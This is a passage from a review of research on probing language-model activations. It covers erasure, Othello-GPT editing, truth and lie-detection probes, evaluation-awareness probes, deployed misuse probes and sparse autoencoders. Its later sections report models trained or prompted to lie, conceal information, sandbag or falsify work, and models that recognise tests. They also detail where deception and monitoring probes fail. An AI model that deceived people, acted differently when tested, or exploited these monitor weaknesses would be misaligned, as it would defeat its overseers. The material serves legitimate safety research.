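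Because LEACE removes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, fitting it to activations already changed by erasure at earlier layers. When *LEACE* did this for parts of speech in LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier eraser that does not correct for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Both methods remove all the part-of-speech information a linear probe could find, so the earlier eraser's extra loss probably comes from damage to other information.

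### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

To make a linear probe give the value t, researchers can move the activation along the probe's weights:

h′ = h + [(t − w · h − b) / ‖w‖²] w.

Moving along a probe's direction is the smallest edit that reaches a given probe score, but it can alter other features. In the French example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, −1) along the probe (1, −1) reaches the French score of 2. This edit adds the French vector (2, 0) and subtracts the formality vector (1, 1), so it makes the text French but also less formal.

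The best-known editing experiment uses the board game Othello. A player must place each disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. It received only lists of moves such as "A4", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another model, trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves, erred just 0.02 per cent of the time.

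Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4 per cent of tiles, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent, compared with more than 25 per cent on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

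A nonlinear probe has no single direction to edit along, so they changed the activation x by gradient descent, with the probe held fixed:

x ← x − α ∂Loss(probe(x), desired board) / ∂x.

They repeated this until the probe's output matched the board with one tile changed. They edited the last position at five successive layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the old board from unedited activations. They then took the model's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the wrong moves included and the legal moves missed. On 1,000 boards that can arise in play, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Imitation of familiar positions cannot explain success on impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that the model uses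 its representation of the board to choose moves.

A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used the same trained weights but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", which made linear probes almost perfect. They could also control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe cannot combine two features in that way, but a hidden layer can, so the earlier nonlinear probe had probably done part of the computation itself. Li and colleagues had correctly concluded that the model uses a board representation, but their successful edits did not reveal that they had its form wrong.

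Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervision. This extends the evidence that models represent the board, but does not test whether they use that representation.

### Between reading and steering

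Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three grades of evidence:

- **Weak decodability:** the probe predicts the feature on new data of the same kind as its training data.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after researchers change the inputs on which the feature depends.
- **Steerability:** editing an activation along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would on the changed input.

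Suppose a robot's instructions always say to pick up the red mug, and a probe predicts the height of the target object. The probe may have learned only to find red mugs. Testing it on more red mugs would not reveal this, but changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the scale to π₀.₅, a robot-control model built on a vision-language model. The feature was task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's duration remaining. A probe at the first layer predicted it well (R² = 0.95), but the predictions barely changed when the instruction named the wrong object. They trained another probe at layer 10, adding examples with wrong instructions labelled "no progress". Its predictions did change with the instruction, although its R² was only 0.33. Because its training data included such swaps, it passed an easier test than their definition requires.

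Shifting the first-layer activations by a fifth of the task failed to steer the robot. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in a demonstration. The first-layer probe still detected unfamiliar situations, in which progress stalls, about as well as detectors trained on labelled failures. A probe that reads a reliable signal can therefore be useful for monitoring even if the model does not use that signal.

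### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

A failed edit may be the probe's fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that regression probes without a penalty on their weights tend to pick directions that the network ignores. Their argument splits activation space into principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The ridge solution for each component then depends on that component alone:

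weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of the activations along that component with the property, σ² is their variance along it, and n is the number of examples. In a finite sample, even an unrelated component has some covariance by chance, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the property. With λ = 0 its weight is therefore about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. A penalty keeps the denominator from falling below λ/n, so the weight shrinks along with σ.

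For example, take n = 8,000 and σ_f = 1:

| Component | σ | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, almost constant | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, chance covariance gives the useless component more than four times the weight of the useful one.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match the second person's. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the outcomes of such swaps reduced it to 6.4. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from this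 trained direction, while the unpenalised direction was nearly perpendicular to it, at 85 degrees.

In Llama, testing on held-out data would have exposed the bad probe, because its prediction error was 0.05 on training prompts but 0.38 on new ones. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, the unpenalised probe predicted new data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues also fitted probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols in this setting, so chance covariance cannot be the whole explanation, and they leave the rest of it open.

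They recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties and choosing the one whose direction works best in interventions. This is sensible when a suitable intervention exists, but the theory only explains why unpenalised probes fail. It does not guarantee that ridge regression finds a direction the model uses. The experiments cover one language model and one toy network, and the argument is about numerical properties, whereas most probes are classifiers.

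### Which parts of a direction matter

Some of the features a probe weights may not affect behaviour, even when the probe's whole direction does. *Decodability is Not Causality* uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to decompose a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 even though the prompts told the model to answer deceptively.

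The study ranked the features by how closely their directions align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in them affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The study then subtracted 16 features at a time from the layer 20 activations and counted how often the answer flipped.

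| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe score | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared by the two rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent, so the 16 shared features account for about two thirds of its effect. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent. The first row differs from the third because it includes how strongly each feature is active, and a feature may align perfectly with a probe but hardly ever be active.

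The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the study chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. The removals did not make the model honest either. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The shared features push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

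In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a probe's score back to its sources with a method they call concept-targeted attribution. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned features. This lets them follow contributions backwards along linear paths. Researchers usually start such a trace at the logit of the next token, but Palit and colleagues start at the probe's score, θ · x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the residual vector.

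For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, two features from the first layer provided most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, so the probe relies heavily on vocabulary. For sentiment, the most informative feature was equally active on positive and negative reviews and seems to detect what kind of text the input is.

Palit and colleagues also traced the next token and removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces. Removing those specific to the toxicity probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those specific to the token changed it every time but left the probe's score at 101.8. They infer that the model uses separate circuits to recognise a concept and to produce output. But they chose the first group for being absent from the next token's trace, which partly guarantees that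 removing it won't change that token, and they did not test effects on later tokens. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features specific to that probe changed a quarter of the next tokens in Gemma and had almost no effect on the probe's score in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Across layers and over training

A property can become decodable at one layer and start to affect the output at another. Huang and Chang also examined the summary position their counting network uses to make its prediction. Probes read the count there with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that activation between images changed the answer only in the last layers. They tentatively suggest that attention keeps writing to the position until then, diluting any activation copied in earlier. The middle-layer object activations, which do affect the answer, seem to hold only part of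 the count. Copying one from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2, but never to 3.

During training, probes can also find information before the model's predictions improve much. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on ten problems such as binary addition and graph search. On several, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. During the flat stretch, probes could already decode intermediate results, such as the carry bits in addition. Naidu and colleagues suggest that getting a few carries right barely helps until the model has learned every part of the procedure.

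They tested whether the models use these features by removing them, moving each activation to the nearest point where the probe was undecided. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition. These addition models had already learned the task almost perfectly, so the ablations show that finished models use the carries, but not that carries influenced the output while the loss was flat. Many of the early features also became harder to decode after the loss fell, perhaps because the models had switched to other representations.

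### What an intervention leaves open

A model may still use a property even if erasing it changes nothing, because INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent all nonlinear recovery of a property without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. A failed edit is also inconclusive. If Emneby and colleagues had used only the unpenalised probe, they would have concluded that Llama does not use birth year at layer 8.

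A large effect can also mislead, because erasing one property may remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse parts of speech, so losing the tags is enough to explain that damage. For dependency labels it recovered only to 74 per cent, so the erasure must have removed something else. Edits can also push activations to values that never occur naturally, activating pathways the model does not normally use. Emneby and colleagues reduce this risk in Llama by swapping in only values that the probed direction takes on real prompts.

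## Probes for truthfulness, deception and test awareness in large models

Since 2022, researchers have tried to use probes to detect whether a large language model takes a statement to be true, whether it is lying, and whether it recognises a prompt as a test. Labels are harder to get than in the earlier experiments because nobody has a record of what a language model believes. In those experiments, linguists could annotate a sentence's syntax, and the rules of Othello determined the state of the board.

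### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It saves the activation at the last token of each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the others, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. A linear probe with a sigmoid converts the results into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

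(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1. A probe could do this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were correct 67.2 per cent of the time after a correction for bias towards one option, and logistic regression with labels was correct 83.7 per cent of the time. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered examples in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall.

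However, nothing in the objective refers to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can satisfy it perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest, both terms are zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so they trained probes on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly. When the prompts gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict hers.

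### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They took activations from LLaMA-2 models at the full stop that ends each statement, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two topics have little in common besides truth, so this is good evidence of a general truth direction. Adding such directions to the activations also shifted the models' outputs from "false" towards "true".

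Probes transferred less reliably when another feature was correlated with truth in the training data. Among plain statements about cities, the true ones pair a city with a closely associated country, while among negated statements the false ones do. Suppose a model stores truth as +1 or −1 in one coordinate and association as +2 or −2 in another. A difference-in-means probe trained only on plain statements then has the direction (1, 2). If the training data contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, association averages out and the direction is (1, 0).

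| Statement | Activation | Probe trained on plain statements | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 (wrong) | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 (wrong) | −1 |

The first probe is always right on the kind of data it was trained on and always wrong on the other kind. Marks and Tegmark saw the same pattern in real models, though it was less clear-cut. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlated with truth at 0.85 for plain city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth diverge. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets. Marks and Tegmark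 used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why a model might acquire a truth direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so tracking truth helps to predict later text. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts, then learned over a longer stretch of training to separate true from false linearly.

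### Lies on instruction and lies from training

A lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a probe that detects false statements does not necessarily detect lies. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained a probe to detect deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and retest this method in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data pair the same factual sentences with two kinds of system prompt, one asking for honesty and the other for deception. Each sentence is cut off five words before its end, and the probe is trained on the activations of the last five remaining tokens at a single layer. To score a reply, the probe averages over all the reply's tokens. The threshold is set so that 1 per cent of ordinary replies count as deceptive.

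The sentences are identical in both classes, so the probe cannot use their wording. It can still learn to detect an instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each reply. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the deceptive replies on a role-playing dataset.

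Cooney and colleagues then tested several detectors on two kinds of lie. First, they prompted models to give wrong answers to trivia questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. Second, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen, an open language model, to hide something. One of these models treats the user as female when translating into French but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it had the correct information. They retrained every detector on each fine-tuned model. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

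| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The second probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie in the last message?", and the third detector uses no activations. Apollo's probe has close to chance balanced accuracy on trained lies, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still scores many lies above honest replies. Part of the drop in balanced accuracy therefore comes from a classification threshold that no longer fits the probe's scores.

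When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model hide the user's gender, Apollo's probe again scored about 0.5, so fine-tuning does not fully explain its low score either. Perhaps a probe trained on statements of fact does not detect denials of knowledge. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause that probe's drop. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that showed up in that reasoning.

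*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, produced similar failures. One of its seven datasets contains lies about hazardous knowledge, where the truth of a reply depends on what the model knows. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), only a probe trained on the benchmark could detect those lies. But labels of this kind can be wrong, so a model marked as lying may have told the truth. Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the answer key for a related dataset in the collection, and its answers differed from the key on 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the replies labelled honest.

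### Does the model recognise a test?

A test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Researchers can look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

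Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for test awareness in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used six training sets, including paired prompts about testing and deployment, and computed a difference in means at each of the model's 80 layers. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts. The six resulting AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same benchmark used to choose the layers.

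The probe chosen for further work, from layer 23, scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517, so the probe was detecting more than length or special characters. It classified 100 per cent of the prompts in one deception test as test-like and 94.2 per cent in another. But it also flagged real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark items. The labels recorded where each prompt came from, but a model may represent a benchmark question as an ordinary request or an odd request as a test.

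Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to label its own evaluation awareness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The model used the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8 per cent of real user chats. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to below 1 per cent on every dataset.

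Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten probes to the original Qwen model, which had no information about the sign, and tested whether the probes could predict the sign from the new model's activations. The best probe was built from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test. Its median AUROC over four datasets was 0.661 at the position just before the reasoning starts. The table compares it with a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts that explicitly describe an evaluation or a deployment.

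| Dataset | Best probe | Probe from paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BBH are hard to trust because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On two of the other three datasets, even the best probe was indistinguishable from guessing. Four probes built from paired prompts, including one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

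The sign mostly follows cues that a prompt is an exam question and hardly follows suspicion about why somebody is asking, so this test would mark down a probe for the broader idea of evaluation when it detects that suspicion. Although the probe from paired prompts could not predict use of the sign, adding its direction at six layers raised that use on real user chats from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9 per cent.

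### When something else comes with the label

In many of these failures, as in the earlier example where all the French texts came from newspapers, the probe learned a feature that only happened to accompany the label in training. Its score then fell on data where that feature was missing or its relation to the label was reversed.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on embeddings of models' replies to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The probes detected 89 per cent of cases when the deceptive and honest replies came from different models, but only 2 per cent when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. These probes were not trained on the models' own activations, but probes that are could fail in the same way.

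More varied training data, which researchers often recommend, helped Marks and Tegmark, whose negated statements reversed a particular correlation. General variety has helped less. When Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on a wider range of deceptive prompts, its median balanced accuracy over 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

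In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a more powerful kind of detector, whole language models fine-tuned to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Training on half of their lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75, and combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

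Varied data therefore seem to help most when researchers know which feature correlates with the label and include examples where one appears without the other. Matched negatives do this by pairing each positive example with a harmless one that resembles it. Apollo, for example, used identical sentences under different instructions. This removed wording as a clue, but the probe still failed on a different style of lie.

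### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on an easier problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which experts can label without knowing what the model believes. A probe also needs little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. The company used the results to deploy probes against misuse in Gemini.

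The training data included harmless requests matched to the harmful ones, such as a request to explain how a well-known security breach happened. The main difficulty was that most of the probes were trained on short prompts, while Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attack may occupy a tiny part of them. For example, if a probe gives each of 100 consecutive harmful tokens a score of 5 and each of 899,900 harmless ones −1, the average is −0.9993, compared with −1 without the attack. If the probe instead averages over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, it returns 5.

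Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of pooling the token scores. An attention probe weights tokens by learned importance before averaging. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed the moving-average probe in 2025. It updates a running score by averaging it with each new token's score, then takes the highest value reached.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Attacks missed in multi-turn chats (%) |
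|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Attention, all tokens | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |

Taking the maximum score across a prompt catches short attacks, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. The moving-average probe flagged 75.4 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, avoided most of these false alarms. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Pooling solved most of the length problem, but the selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns. All but one of these probes used the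 same training data, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the matched negatives contributed.

### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays transcripts of tool-using Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes layer 27 for signs that the agent falsified something. The AUROC is 0.979. With a threshold that flags 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification. With a threshold that flags 1 per cent, it catches only 18.9 per cent.

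Suppose one run in 10,000 involves falsification and these false-positive rates apply per run. Of a million runs, 100 involve falsification and 999,900 do not.

| False-positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.28% |
| 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.19% |

In general, if a fraction π of runs are positive, the probe catches a fraction r of those, and f is the false-positive rate, then

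share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but misses two thirds of the real cases, so each alarm is less likely to be real. For half the alarms to be real with 57 cases caught, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.006 per cent. If one run in ten involved falsification, about 76 per cent of alarms at the 2 per cent threshold would be real. The calculation also overstates how well the probe would do, because an agent takes many turns. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent per turn, a third of honest 20-turn runs would trigger at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

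For this reason, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Passing about 8 per cent of prompts from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

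## Features found without labels, and how they compare with probes

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. If a chat model tracked whether its user was a journalist, a researcher would have to suspect this and collect labeled examples before a probe could find it. Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, need no labels. They learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers then work out which inputs activate each direction.

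### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into m numbers called latents, most of them zero, and the decoder uses the latents to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec.

The directions d₁ to d_m all have length 1, and there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 of them active on a typical token. Training minimises the average over many activations of

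‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity in the latents. If the model stores its features in superposition, researchers hope that learning the model's own feature directions will give the lowest total loss.

The loss does not guarantee this. Suppose a model marks French text by adding (1, 0) and formal text by adding (0, 1), and take λ = 0.2.

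| Text | Latents used | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | "French" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| French and formal | "French" and "formal" | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| French and formal | "formal French", along (1, 1) | 1.31 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The penalty makes every strength slightly too low, because a latent at 0.9 gives a lower total loss than one at 1. It also favours a single latent for formal French over the two features that the model stores, if the combination is common enough to be worth a latent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites earlier evidence that autoencoders do merge correlated features this way.

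Among newer designs, TopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation from its first few latents alone and from increasingly large groups, so the first latents tend to learn general features.

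### From a direction to a description

73,728 latents are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". They then gave a second copy of the model only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and had it predict which ones did. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

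The score measures how well a description predicts activity on these passages. Because the inactive passages are random, a description can be much too broad and still score well. For example, "medical text" would score well for a latent that responds to a single drug, since few random passages are medical.

Autoencoders also lose part of the activation. The usual measure is

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations).

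A JumpReLU autoencoder with about 160 active latents explained 85 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations. Leaving out a rare feature adds very little to the average error, so an autoencoder may miss features needed to find rare behaviour such as deception.

### The same tasks, with and without labels

Researchers use sparse probing to compare autoencoders with probes. They pick the k latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a property, then train a logistic regression on the activations of those latents. If one latent matches the property, k = 1 should be enough to predict it.

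In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations, using 113 datasets. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the probes on latents did worse, including when labels were scarce or noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. A few meaningful latents should help most in those conditions, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to fit accidents of the training set. When Chanin ran the same suite on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 76.3 per cent with one latent and 80.0 per cent with five.

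Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results later that year and made autoencoders a lower research priority. Its main test was detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes worked, and probes on latents performed much worse. In an online exchange with Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, one of the DeepMind researchers said that this experiment was only part of the reason. Attempts at other tasks, such as making a model forget a subject, had also failed. Autoencoders missed some features, and some latents failed to activate on examples where they should have. The few practical successes seemed "niche and contrived".

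Marks replied that sparse probing does not measure how complete or crisp a decomposition is. Even if an autoencoder had split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might generalise no better than one using the whole activation. Marks thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

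Another participant gave a reason why even a perfect latent might score worse than a probe. If the model's concept of harmful intent differed slightly from the benchmark's, with a correlation of 0.98, a latent that captured the model's concept exactly would get some benchmark labels wrong, while a probe trained on those labels could adjust its direction to fit them. The participant suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of predicting a human label. The DeepMind researcher accepted that the model might not have a concept of harmful intent, but thought that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable and that a gap this large still counted against autoencoders.

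They also disagreed about what autoencoders are for. Marks sees most of their value in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". A model that gives the answer it believes and a model that gives the answer its user believes will respond identically whenever the two beliefs agree, and it may be hard to collect labelled cases where they differ. With an autoencoder, a person could in principle read descriptions of the latents and remove the unwanted ones. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a shortcut. They removed the gender latents without any data labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, which Marks accepts makes the result less impressive. A researcher on the DeepMind side doubted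 that labelled data would often be unavailable if people put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

Marks is right that a poor classifier does not prove a poor decomposition. Measuring the decomposition itself requires activations whose true features are known.

### Planted features

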